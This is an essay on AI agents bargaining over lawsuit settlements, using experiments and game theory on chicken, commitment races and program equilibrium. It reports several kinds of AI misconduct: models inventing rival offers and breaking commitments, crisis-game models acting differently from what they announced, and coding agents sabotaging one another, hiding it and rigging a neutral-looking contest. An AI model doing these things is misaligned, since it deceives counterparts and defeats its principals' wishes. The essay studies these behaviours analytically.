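The same study varied the parties' outside options and time pressure, but the prices mostly didn't change. GPT-4o-mini's deals stayed at $225,000 even when the seller had a strong alternative. Given background details about the house, GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 even when the buyer had the strong alternative. This would be a serious defect in a lawsuit, where a strong case should settle for more than a weak one because its expected result at trial is better.

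Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not bargain better. Their evidence comes from one company's small models, and experiments with a wider range of models mostly contradict their conclusion.

### Does the stronger agent win?

The best evidence from bargaining over real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment with 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted items, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without asking the employees for approval.

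Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people afterwards brought in the goods and exchanged them.

To isolate the effect of the model, Anthropic compared prices for the same items across the four runs. Opus sellers got $2.68 more per item than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

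These gaps may overstate bargaining skill because the agents chose whom to deal with. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have found more eager buyers as well as bargained harder with them. An injured person usually has only one insurer to negotiate with, so any advantage from finding a better counterpart would disappear.

Anthropic also says that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, participants rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Their preferences between whole outcomes are less clear. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their outcome with Opus and 11 their outcome with Haiku. That split could easily arise by chance, but the sample is also too small to rule out a real preference for Opus. Participants saw the results of all four markets side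 by side, whereas a claimant sees one settlement, with nothing to compare it to, and is even less likely to notice a weak agent.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, haggle over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had one of five budgets. The stronger models generally got better prices in both roles, but the choice of seller model affected prices more than the choice of buyer model. Average discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers facing a GPT-3.5 seller, but by 14.9 points between the best and worst sellers facing a GPT-3.5 buyer.

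Total profit depended on both the margin per sale and the number of sales. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate on completed sales but completed few. GPT-3.5 sold readily, but at thin margins. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which kept their prices up without losing too many sales, made the highest total profits. An insurer faces the same trade-off between the amount it pays in settlements and the number of claims that go to court.

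Zhu and colleagues also describe buyers that exceeded their budgets, sellers that went below cost, and pairs that kept bargaining without reaching a deal. Buyers with large budgets settled sooner and got smaller discounts on the same products, although their instructions always asked for the lowest price. The lowest of the five budgets was less than the wholesale cost, so any deal at that level either exceeded the buyer's budget or fell below the seller's cost. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The newer agents that Zhang and colleagues tested almost never accepted a price beyond their limit, which suggests that such violations are becoming less common.

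When both models come from the same company, the stronger one still gets more of the profit. Liang and Xu set GPT-5.2 against the smaller GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini got 35% of the profit as the buyer, and GPT-5.2 got 52% in the same role. As the seller, GPT-5.2 gained mainly by holding out longer.

Between companies, the ranking breaks down. Liang and Xu also paired the best models of three companies in both roles, with the following results for the buyer's share of the profit, rounded to whole percentages:

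| Seller's model | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gets more as a buyer than either rival does against the same seller, but as a seller it gives away more than either rival does to the same buyer. When it bargains with itself, these tendencies combine and the buyer takes nine-tenths of the profit. A single ranking of strength therefore can't predict who wins, and a company that tests an agent only against copies of itself could badly misjudge it. Bargaining over a supply contract doesn't show that Qwen would be a soft plaintiff, even though a plaintiff is in effect selling a claim to the insurer. The instructions for buyer and seller differ, and Liang and Xu cannot say what in the models' training causes the pattern.

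An agent can also bargain well and still disappoint its principal because it misunderstands what the principal wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Claude talked to each person about their taste for about five minutes, and their agents then traded the books. Participants also ranked ten books themselves. When these books were compared in pairs, the agents correctly predicted which one their principal preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well but knew too little about the people they represented, which was the main reason the market fell short.

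In a settlement, the missing information would include how much the plaintiff dreads testifying or how soon the rent is due. A short interview is unlikely to reveal all of this.

### Do instructions and tone matter?

Anthropic reran the book market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model mattered more than the instructions. The earlier market provided similar evidence. Some participants had asked Claude to bargain hard, including one who told it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of such instructions on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After allowing for that, Anthropic could not distinguish the remaining difference from chance.

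The results of a much larger experiment seem to conflict with this. Researchers at MIT held an open competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Liang and Xu report that 286 people took part, that their agents completed 182,812 negotiations, and that the strategy in the instructions was a central influence on the results. Shah and colleagues report that agents that came across as warm reached agreement more often and created more value in negotiations where both sides could gain.

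Both results can hold, because warmth could help agents find deals that suit both sides, and avoid impasse, without helping either side get a better price. When two people haggle over the price of a bike, every dollar one gains comes from the other. When a deal has several parts, the two sides can trade one part for another. Suppose an insurer offers $95,000 next week instead of $100,000 in six months. A plaintiff with overdue rent may prefer the quick money, and the insurer saves $5,000. An agent has to find out about the rent before it can propose this, and a friendly exchange makes that easier.

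The evidence that aggression does nothing is also thin. Anthropic had Claude judge from the interviews who had asked for an aggressive agent, rather than assigning aggression at random, and with only 69 participants it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Anthropic also adjusted for asking prices, which may have removed part of the effect, since naming a high price is one of the main things an aggressive seller does. But the aggressive sellers may have asked for more because they owned better things. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's instructions affect how well their agents do.

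Zhang and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the effect of tone. All 13 agents did worse against simulated opponents whose messages gave reliable hints about their attitude than against those whose messages revealed little, by about 1 to 6 percentage points of the bargaining range. Although the hints should have been useful, Zhang and colleagues report that agents conceded too much to a friendly opponent and reacted badly to a pushy one. Most agents got their lowest share from an opponent that combined hard bargaining with pressure in its messages. A warm style might therefore work partly because the other agent concedes too much in response, and pressure might also work, at least against current models.

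In a second version of the test, seeing the names and usual prices of products sold on Amazon reduced the penalty for all eleven models that took part. A plaintiff's agent that knows what similar injury claims have settled for might likewise be harder to sway with a friendly message.

Instructions matter most when they change how much an agent loses by waiting. In the supply-contract experiment, buyers who bargained against a copy of the same model got 71% of the profit when they were the more patient side and 40% when the seller was. As Rubinstein predicted, the more patient side did better, but the agents split the profit more evenly than in equilibrium, where the buyer would get 91% and 13% in those two cases. A plaintiff who urgently needs money would do better against an agent with this tendency than against a perfectly calculating insurer.

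Patience affected the split more than the buyer's demand, the order of play or the strength of the model did, but all four together accounted for only 15% of the variation between deals. Liang and Xu see patience's influence as an opportunity for principals, who can give an agent any discount factor they like, however much delay actually hurts them. In their experiment, though, the instructions gave both agents each side's discount factor. An insurer without that information would have good reason to doubt a plaintiff's agent that claims to be in no hurry.

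Some agents also make things up. Shah and colleagues found that in the house sale, OpenAI's o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of its negotiations, compared with 3% for people. Such deception was more common when the prompt contained less background information. An insurer can check some claims about a lawsuit, such as whether the plaintiff has filed one, more easily than a home buyer can check whether a rival bidder exists, but a claim that the plaintiff is willing to go to trial is harder to check.

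### What carries over to a lawsuit?

A lawsuit differs from these games mainly in what happens when talks fail. In the supply-contract game and the simulator test, both sides get zero, whereas in a lawsuit they go to trial, which may be worth $120,000 to the plaintiff after costs. An agent therefore has to be as good at refusing a settlement worth less than the trial as it is at reaching agreement. In the house sale, changing the outside options often had no sensible effect on the price. In the simulator test, agents almost never accepted a price beyond their limit, which is reassuring, but they were given that limit as an exact number, while a plaintiff can only estimate it.

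The experiments also leave out optimism. Their agents have private information about their own costs, values or demand, but they don't hold conflicting estimates of the same future event, such as a verdict. An agent with an optimistic principal might give way because the other side sounds confident, and the case would then settle, perhaps at a price the principal would have refused.

This makes it risky to treat a high settlement rate as good news. Suppose an agreement-prone agent represents the insurer, which faces equal numbers of weaker and stronger plaintiffs. The agent might offer everyone $120,000, which settles every case but costs the insurer $20,000 more per claim than necessary. If agreement-prone agents represent the plaintiffs instead and all accept $40,000, the stronger plaintiffs each give up $80,000. The settlement rate is 100% in both examples, so only the settlement amounts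 show which side's agent has failed.

Human approval would catch some of these failures. Liang and Xu left out the checks that companies normally put around purchasing software because they wanted to measure the models alone, and Anthropic says people should not deploy agents the way its market did, without human sign-off. A client or lawyer who reviews a settlement can easily spot an offer below an agreed minimum, but a settlement $10,000 lower than a better agent would have achieved looks ordinary, like the deals that participants in Anthropic's market rated as fair.

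The size and number of disputes matter too. The median item in Anthropic's market sold for $12, so a mistake cost someone a few dollars. Most injured people settle one claim that matters a great deal to them, while an insurer settles thousands. Zhang and colleagues found that each model kept a recognizable bargaining style against all six kinds of simulated opponent. An insurer that meets the same plaintiff-side agent in hundreds of claims could learn how much it usually concedes. None of the experiments described here allowed that kind of learning between negotiations.

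These experiments also don't show how people would settle. GPT-4o and the human players in the chip game made almost the same total gains, but through different kinds of trades, and in the house sale the models' prices were further from the middle than people's. If a law firm had two agents bargain over a case to predict what the human adjuster would pay, it might get a plausible figure for the wrong reasons. Qian and colleagues kept people and models in separate groups, so their results also provide little evidence of how either would change its behavior when facing the other.

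A closer test of settlement would give each agent a case file with some facts the other cannot see, charge both sides for a trial, and draw a verdict at random whenever talks fail. It would also include cases where the agents start with different odds. The example with weaker and stronger plaintiffs would be a good place to start, because in theory half the cases should go to trial if the insurer can make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer. A much lower trial rate would mean that either the insurer's agents were paying too much or the plaintiffs' agents were accepting too little, and the settlement amounts would show which.

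## When does bargaining between machines become a game of chicken?

The agents in the pricing experiments could recover from a bad opening offer by making another. Talks are much more likely to fail when each side has to choose its position before knowing the other's and can't change it afterwards.

### From the demand game to chicken

The simplest model of this situation is the Nash demand game, which John Nash described in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Two players simultaneously make one demand each for a share of a sum. If the demands add up to no more than the sum, both players get what they asked for; otherwise, both get nothing.

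In the running example, the sum is the $40,000 surplus. Any two demands that add up to exactly $40,000 form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only their own demand. The players could demand $20,000 each, or the plaintiff could demand $30,000 and the insurer $10,000. Even in the uneven split, the insurer would get less by asking for less and nothing by asking for more. But the players may aim at different equilibria. If each expects to get $30,000, they demand $60,000 in total and go to trial.

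To turn this into chicken, suppose that each principal can lock its agent into one of two figures. The plaintiff's agent can be hard and demand $110,000, or soft and accept $90,000. The insurer's agent can be hard and offer $90,000, or soft and pay $110,000. The figures are secret and final. As on Cybersettle, software settles the case at the midpoint of the two figures if the insurer's is at least as high as the plaintiff's.

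If both agents are soft, the figures overlap and the case settles at $100,000. If only one is hard, the figures meet exactly at that agent's number. If both are hard, $20,000 separates them and the case goes to trial. This table shows what the plaintiff and the insurer gain compared with a trial, in thousands of dollars, with the plaintiff's gain first:

| | Insurer's agent is soft | Insurer's agent is hard |
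|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's agent is soft | 20, 20 (settles at $100,000) | 10, 30 (settles at $90,000) |
| Plaintiff's agent is hard | 30, 10 (settles at $110,000) | 0, 0 (trial) |

Chicken is a game in which each side wants the other to yield and both lose most if neither yields. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face.

### Solving the game

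Each agent does better by being hard against a soft opponent (30 rather than 20) and soft against a hard one (10 rather than 0). The game therefore has two equilibria in which exactly one side yields. Neither equilibrium wastes any money, but the plaintiff prefers one and the insurer prefers the other. Both being soft isn't an equilibrium, even though it looks fairest, because either side could gain another $10,000 by switching to hard.

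In a third equilibrium, each side is hard only some of the time. Let *q* be the chance that the other agent is hard. A hard agent gains 30 when it meets a soft one and nothing otherwise, so it averages 30(1 − *q*). A soft agent averages 20(1 − *q*) + 10*q*, or 20 − 10*q*. A side will mix the two only if they pay equally well:

30(1 − *q*) = 20 − 10*q*, which gives *q* = 1/2

Each agent is hard half the time, so both are hard in a quarter of cases, and those cases go to trial. Each side gains $15,000 on average, compared with $20,000 if both were always soft.

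It is more natural to read this as a large market in which half the agents on each side are hard and nobody knows which kind they will meet, since few principals would flip a coin to choose a bargaining position. That balance is unstable. If 60% of insurers' agents were hard, a plaintiff's agent would average $14,000 by being soft and $12,000 by being hard. Plaintiffs would switch to soft, which would make being hard even more profitable for insurers. Every case could end up settling at $90,000, which would waste none of the surplus but leave plaintiffs with only a quarter of it.

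People bargain more carefully when failed talks cost them more. Suppose each side had to pay a further $20,000 whenever talks failed. If *q* is the chance that the other side's agent is hard, a hard agent would average 30(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, in thousands of dollars, and a soft one would still average 20 − 10*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 1/4, so only one case in sixteen would go to trial. Each side would gain $17,500 on average, and the threat of the penalty would leave both better off.

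This result depends on hard agents still demanding $110,000 for the plaintiff and offering $90,000 for the insurer. But the penalty also widens the bargaining range, to between $60,000 and $140,000. If hard agents still tried to take three-quarters of the surplus, the plaintiff's agent would demand $120,000 and the insurer's would offer $80,000. Every gain in the table would double, agents would again bargain hard half the time, and a quarter of cases would go to trial at twice the cost.

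### Winning by giving up the freedom to concede

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can win by giving up the freedom to concede. If the plaintiff can no longer accept less than $110,000, and the insurer knows it, the insurer has to choose between gaining $10,000 and gaining nothing, so it pays the $110,000. A *commitment* is a restriction on one's own later choices that the other side can see and believe. In the drivers' contest, throwing the steering wheel out of the window is a commitment only if the other driver sees it happen.

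Schelling pointed out that people can commit by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change. In his example, a car insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

Committing to a demand works badly when both sides try it. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982), two bargainers each try to commit to a demand without knowing whether the attempt will hold. Each then learns how much it would lose by backing down. If both would lose too much, their incompatible demands stand and the talks fail. This can happen even when neither side has private information about the case and both agree on the odds at trial.

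A simplified version with the running example's numbers shows how strong the temptation to commit is. Suppose an attempt to commit holds with probability *s*, and otherwise the agent goes back to being soft. If the other side doesn't try to commit, trying gains 20 + 10*s* on average and not trying gains 20. If the other side does try, trying gains 20(1 − *s*²) on average and not trying gains 20 − 10*s*. Whenever *s* is below one-half, trying gains more whatever the other side does, so both sides try and the talks fail with probability *s*².

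When commitments hold 10% of the time, 1% of cases therefore go to trial. When they hold 40% of the time, 16% of cases go to trial, and each side gains $16,800 instead of $20,000. Once commitments hold more than half the time, it is no longer an equilibrium for both sides always to try to commit. In the mixed equilibrium, they try less often as commitments become more reliable, and the share of cases that go to trial stays at a quarter. In this model, most of the harm comes from making weak commitments moderately reliable.

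### Why software makes commitment cheap, and when to believe it

A human adjuster who calls $90,000 a final offer may have to listen to an injured person plead for more, and can phone a manager for permission to offer it. A program applies the same limit to every claimant, and setting that limit takes one line in a settings file or a prompt. The principal can also refuse to read messages before the deadline, so nobody is available to change the limit.

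Such commitments are harder to believe because any agent can easily say it has no authority to go above $90,000. The other side usually can't see the agent's settings, and the principal could change them anyway. Once a plaintiff has refused $90,000 for good, the insurer would rather pay $110,000 than go to trial, so the plaintiff can expect someone at the insurer to overrule the agent.

An opponent has better reason to believe a commitment when backing down would cost the principal more than a trial. An insurer that pays $110,000 to avoid one trial saves $10,000. But if news of the payment leads one later claimant to hold out for and get $110,000 instead of taking $90,000, the insurer loses $20,000. Going to trial over a single claim can then make sense, as Schelling's example suggests. A contract that makes the principal pay an outsider a large sum for exceeding the limit could also make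 backing down more expensive than a trial. A record of past cases helps too, if the other side can check how often the agent held firm.

A person with one claim has no such record. A company that bargains for thousands of injured people could build one, but only by letting some clients' cases go to trial. Those clients would bear the burden of building a reputation that benefits later ones.

An agent's stated intention is, by itself, weak evidence of what it will do. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often models from three families broke their commitments over ten rounds of several games. The Llama model broke 98% of its commitments in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but only 10% in a game about a shared resource. Claude broke 27% in the bill game and 54% in the resource game. The paper publishes no rates for chicken, but the closest game with published rates is probably the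 volunteer game, where everyone hopes that someone else will bear a cost. In that game GPT broke 29% of its commitments, Claude 62% and Llama 66%. An agent that has kept its commitments in one kind of dispute may therefore break them in another.

An opponent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a sincere limit as a bluff. A plaintiff whose chatbot has overestimated the award may really prefer a trial to settling for $100,000. The insurer can't distinguish this from hard bargaining, and if it waits for the plaintiff to yield, it will end up in court.

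### How hard do agents play without being told to?

By default, most language models play chicken cautiously. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 standard games, most of them for ten rounds. In chicken, 20 of the 25 took the risky option in fewer than 9% of rounds. In bargaining games such as the Nash demand game, models paired with different models mostly asked for between 32% and 51% of the total. Two agents that each asked for 40% of the $40,000 surplus would get $16,000 each and leave $8,000 unclaimed.

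How often a model cooperated in other games did not predict how much it demanded. In games where players gain by exploiting a partner's cooperation, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the models' demands stayed in the same narrow band. Affonso has the least evidence on the strongest models, which faced only scripted opponents and played each condition once. The experiment therefore doesn't show how two of them would play chicken against each other.

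Timid agents are also easy to exploit. Against an agent that is hard 9% of the time, a hard agent in the running example would gain $27,300 on average and a soft one $19,100. An insurer or a plaintiffs' firm that noticed this would have good reason to instruct its agent to be hard. The low rate of crashes between agents that follow their defaults is therefore a poor predictor of the rate once principals start choosing the instructions.

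Results vary more when the game is presented as a story. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 379 chicken scenarios about high-stakes dilemmas for *GT-HARMBENCH* and asked 15 models to advise the people on both sides. They report that both sides yielded in 77% of cases on average. That figure is probably too high, because their score also credits outcomes where only one side yields if the total payoff is as high as when both do. On that score, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 92% and the small Qwen3 8B only 36%.

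The models became more self-interested when the prompt included numbers. Across the chicken and prisoner's dilemma scenarios, adding explicit payoffs reduced the share of choices with the highest total payoff by 10.6 percentage points on average. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by exploiting the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both do it than if neither does.) Settlement talks are full of numbers, so models may be less cooperative in them than in the scenarios without numbers.

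Cobben and colleagues gave six models versions of the scenarios in which the two sides could exchange messages or sign a binding contract. Both additions improved results on average across all the games but worsened them in chicken. The share of chicken games in which neither side yielded rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with contracts, because models that learned the other party would swerve often went straight.

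This matches the payoff table, where the best reply to a soft agent is to be hard. Because both sides received the same reassurance, both went hard and crashed. The contracts were only text in the prompt and nothing enforced them, so the experiment did not test binding commitments. But it suggests that a plaintiff's agent should be careful about telling an insurer that the plaintiff is flexible.

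How hard an agent bargains can also depend on which model its principal uses. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten freely downloadable models play single rounds of chicken against each other. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 took the aggressive option in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. A company that switched between these versions to save money or improve quality could change how its agent bargains without editing its instructions.

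The aggressive version had the lowest score of the ten, 69.6 out of 100, and the smallest version had the highest, 87.5. This fits Schelling's argument. The models met for one round and could not identify their opponents, so they could not adjust to the aggressive version, which almost never swerved. It lost points in every crash without making its opponents any more likely to yield.

### What happens when a conflict can escalate

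Over many rounds, a player can also use *brinkmanship*, deliberately raising the risk of a mutually harmful breakdown to make the other side yield. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested this by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

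Eight of the actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Threats seldom worked. When a model took an action at the nuclear level, which began with placing forces on alert, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. In two games, an accident turned GPT-5.2's choice into all-out nuclear war. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Brinkmanship often fails like this, because a player who doesn't intend to crash can still choose steps that make a crash likely. A plaintiff's lawyer who plans to accept an offer on the last evening before trial takes a similar risk, since the client may not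 answer the phone.

Deadlines changed the models' behavior. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different crisis stories, which may explain part of the change. Lawsuits have trial dates, so a company that tests its agent only in open-ended talks could miss how it behaves in the final week before trial.

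A known ending was even more destructive in a much simpler experiment in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026). Four models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, in a game that ended as soon as anyone attacked. When two agents did not know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in an attack. When they knew it would last exactly ten rounds, all 80 games ended in an attack, 60 of them in the first round. The agents often reasoned backward from round ten, where attacking would benefit them, and concluded that there was no point in holding back in any earlier round.

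Chupilkin's game, however, is a prisoner's dilemma rather than chicken. Its worst outcome is to do nothing while the other side attacks, so attacking also protects the agent. In chicken, an agent facing a hard opponent does better by yielding than by crashing. Reasoning backward from a trial date should therefore encourage settlement, because on the last day any figure inside the bargaining range is better than going to court.

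In the repeated game, messages reduced the share of games that ended in an attack from 65% to 42.5%, although they had increased crashes in the chicken scenarios. One likely reason is that a pledge of peace in the repeated game could lead to more peaceful rounds, whereas an agent that promises to yield in a single round of chicken mainly shows the other side that holding firm is safe. Some agents in the repeated game still took advantage of trust. In 27 of the 34 games with messages that ended in an attack, only one side attacked.

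### Agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the experiment closest to everyday office work. Three copies of the same model had orders to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. At the start, no copy had any indication that the others existed. The researchers let them work for four hours and repeated this 120 times for each model.

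The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work, and quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another by locking rivals out of the shared system and stopping their programs, and they disguised what they were doing. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by shutting the others out, while in other runs all but one gave up.

Some agents worked out that the others simply had conflicting orders. They then apologized, repaired the damage, agreed on a truce and asked a human to decide. Truces ended 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace, so the improvement doesn't come only from newer models being gentler. Anthropic concludes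 that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can be quicker to use force.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test which version of the software performed best and let the winner take over. One agent looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favor its own version. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their orders. That ended the conflict, but two of the three principals did not get what they asked for, and neither had agreed to the contest.

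The same article also reports that copies of one model often make the same choice in the same situation. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of a software project the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on one strategy and all defected at the same moment. This tendency affects chicken because the two efficient equilibria in which one side yields require the two sides to behave differently. If the insurer and the plaintiff both use the same model with similar instructions, both may yield or both may hold firm, and a change to the model could move thousands of cases from one outcome to the other at once.

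### From crises to claims

These escalation experiments probably exaggerate how often automated settlement talks would break down. The nuclear game ended with a winner and a loser, and a model that made concessions moved closer to losing. In the running example, by contrast, a plaintiff who yields still gains $10,000 compared with going to trial. The software in Anthropic's experiment could end up in only one language, whereas two parties can divide a sum of money in many ways. Its agents could also obstruct one another by technical means, such as locking a rival out, which agents that can only send and accept offers cannot do.

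Experiments with prices are a better guide to how agents handle money, but the instructions in those experiments left the agents room to concede. Price bargaining resembles the case of the conflicting software orders when principals take that room away. An agent ordered never to accept less than $110,000 cannot settle with one ordered never to pay more than $90,000 unless one of them disobeys. If neither knows the other's orders, each may mistake the other's refusal for stubbornness and keep waiting. When waiting costs both sides money, economists call this a war of attrition.

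An agent's willingness to call a truce makes it harder for its principal to commit to a hard position. An agent that recognizes a deadlock and sets its orders aside, or asks its principal to reconsider, saves both sides the cost of a trial, but a principal who wants to win at chicken needs an agent that will not do this. Once insurers know that a plaintiff's agent asks for new instructions whenever talks stall, they have less reason to believe that its stated limit is final. Better judgment in agents could therefore lead to fewer trials by making hard positions less convincing, unless principals replace the agent with a simple program that cannot reconsider.

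Crashes are most likely where both principals are large, deal with each other often and have a reputation for holding firm, as with an insurer and a big plaintiffs' firm. Each can accept losing some cases to make its limits believable. When the claimant is a person with a single claim, the insurer's threat to go to trial is believable and the claimant's usually isn't, so the likely result is a quick settlement at $90,000.

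## Can agents that read each other's commitments avoid the crash?

Letting agents inspect each other's instructions before they choose a position might help them avoid the crash in a game of chicken, but it also gives an advantage to whoever commits first. As Schelling pointed out, a commitment wins only if the other side can see it.

### The race to commit

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent yields to any believable threat it has learned about, because yielding then leads to a better expected outcome, and it makes threats when it expects others to yield. The agent that commits first can therefore largely control the one that commits later. "First" here refers to the order in which the agents learn of each other's commitments, rather than to clock time.

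In the running example, an insurer that is first to lock in a limit of $90,000 gains $30,000 from settling, while the plaintiff gains $10,000. This gives the insurer a reason to set the limit before the medical records arrive. Suppose the records then raise the expected award from $100,000 to $140,000. The plaintiff now needs at least $120,000, and the insurer would be better off settling for anything up to $160,000, but its agent cannot go above $90,000. The case goes to trial even though the plaintiff never committed to anything.

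Both sides may also commit before either hears from the other. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before news of the other's demand arrives. If the plaintiff and the insurer each demanded 60% of a $40,000 surplus, the plaintiff would ask for $104,000 and the insurer would offer $96,000. That $8,000 gap would lead to a trial that costs them $40,000.

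Kokotajlo argues that foresight may not prevent the crash, because agents benefit collectively from learning more before they commit, but each benefits individually from committing sooner. Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, but that is weak evidence that they will be rare among programs, which can commit much more easily. Kokotajlo is writing about systems far more powerful than a claims agent, and describes his views as "weakly held."

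The plaintiff's agent could respond by making early commitment less profitable than an even split. One way is to accept a final offer of $90,000 just under two-thirds of the time and otherwise go to trial. The insurer gains $30,000 when the agent accepts and nothing when it refuses, so it averages slightly less than the $20,000 it would gain from an even split. An insurer that knows this has no reason to lock in $90,000. But an insurer that locked it in earlier, expecting the plaintiff to yield, still ends up in court more than a third of the time.

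*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an agent can escape the race by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim to say that the scheme could keep a small overlap between demands from ending in disaster. Blind bidding that tolerates small gaps works similarly, and would settle the case with the $8,000 gap. But if both sides know the software will bridge $8,000, each can add $4,000 to its demand, and holding out for more is then as dangerous as before.

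### A program that settles only with its copy

A computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used this to make conditional promises precise. Each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the others before choosing a move. In a program equilibrium, no player could gain by submitting a different program.

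For the game of chicken between the insurer and the plaintiff, both sides could submit this program:

```
if the other side's program is identical to this one:
    play soft
otherwise:
    go to trial
```

The two texts match, so both agents play soft and the case settles at $100,000. If the plaintiff instead submits a program that always demands $110,000, the insurer's program finds a mismatch and goes to trial, and the plaintiff ends up with $80,000 on average instead of $100,000. A cleverer program does no better, because any difference in the text triggers the trial. An insurer that deviates pays $120,000 instead of $100,000, so neither side gains by deviating.

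In ordinary chicken, a player gains by switching to hard against a soft opponent. Here, the switch changes the text of the player's program, and the other program reads the change and responds before the player can gain from it.

But this argument doesn't favor $100,000 over other prices. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could limit it to, which here includes every price from $80,000 to $120,000. The parties are therefore still playing chicken, now over which program to submit. If the plaintiff submits a version that settles at $110,000 and the insurer submits one that settles at $90,000, the texts differ and the case goes to trial.

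### Programs that do not have to match

Exact matching also fails over trivial differences. An extra space, a renamed variable or a software update on one side would send the case to court, even if both programs would have settled at the same price. Two competing vendors would hardly ever submit identical files.

A program could instead run the other side's program to see what it does. If both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this by having the program cooperate with a small probability, say 5%, without running the simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies what that program does against it. Each layer of simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about 20 layers on average.

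In the running example, such a program would always play soft against a soft opponent. It would play soft against a hard opponent 5% of the time and otherwise go to trial. The hard opponent would gain $1,500 on average, compared with $20,000 if it had played soft.

A different approach uses proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes DupocBot, a program that earlier researchers designed for the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It can therefore cooperate with programs whose code is nothing like its own.

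Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the limit on proof length is large enough, even though each can cooperate only after proving that the other will. They are built so that if there is a short enough proof that they cooperate, they do. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, roughly implies that a formal system that can prove this "if" statement can also prove that they cooperate. Each copy's search then finds that proof.

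Neither construction determines the price. If the plaintiff's program looks for proof that the insurer will pay $110,000, and the insurer's program looks for proof that the plaintiff will accept $90,000, the plaintiff's program won't find its proof.

### Can language models read each other's programs?

Proof search suits short programs, but nobody can formally prove that a large language model will accept $100,000. As a practical substitute, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters that judge what the other side's code will do instead of proving it.

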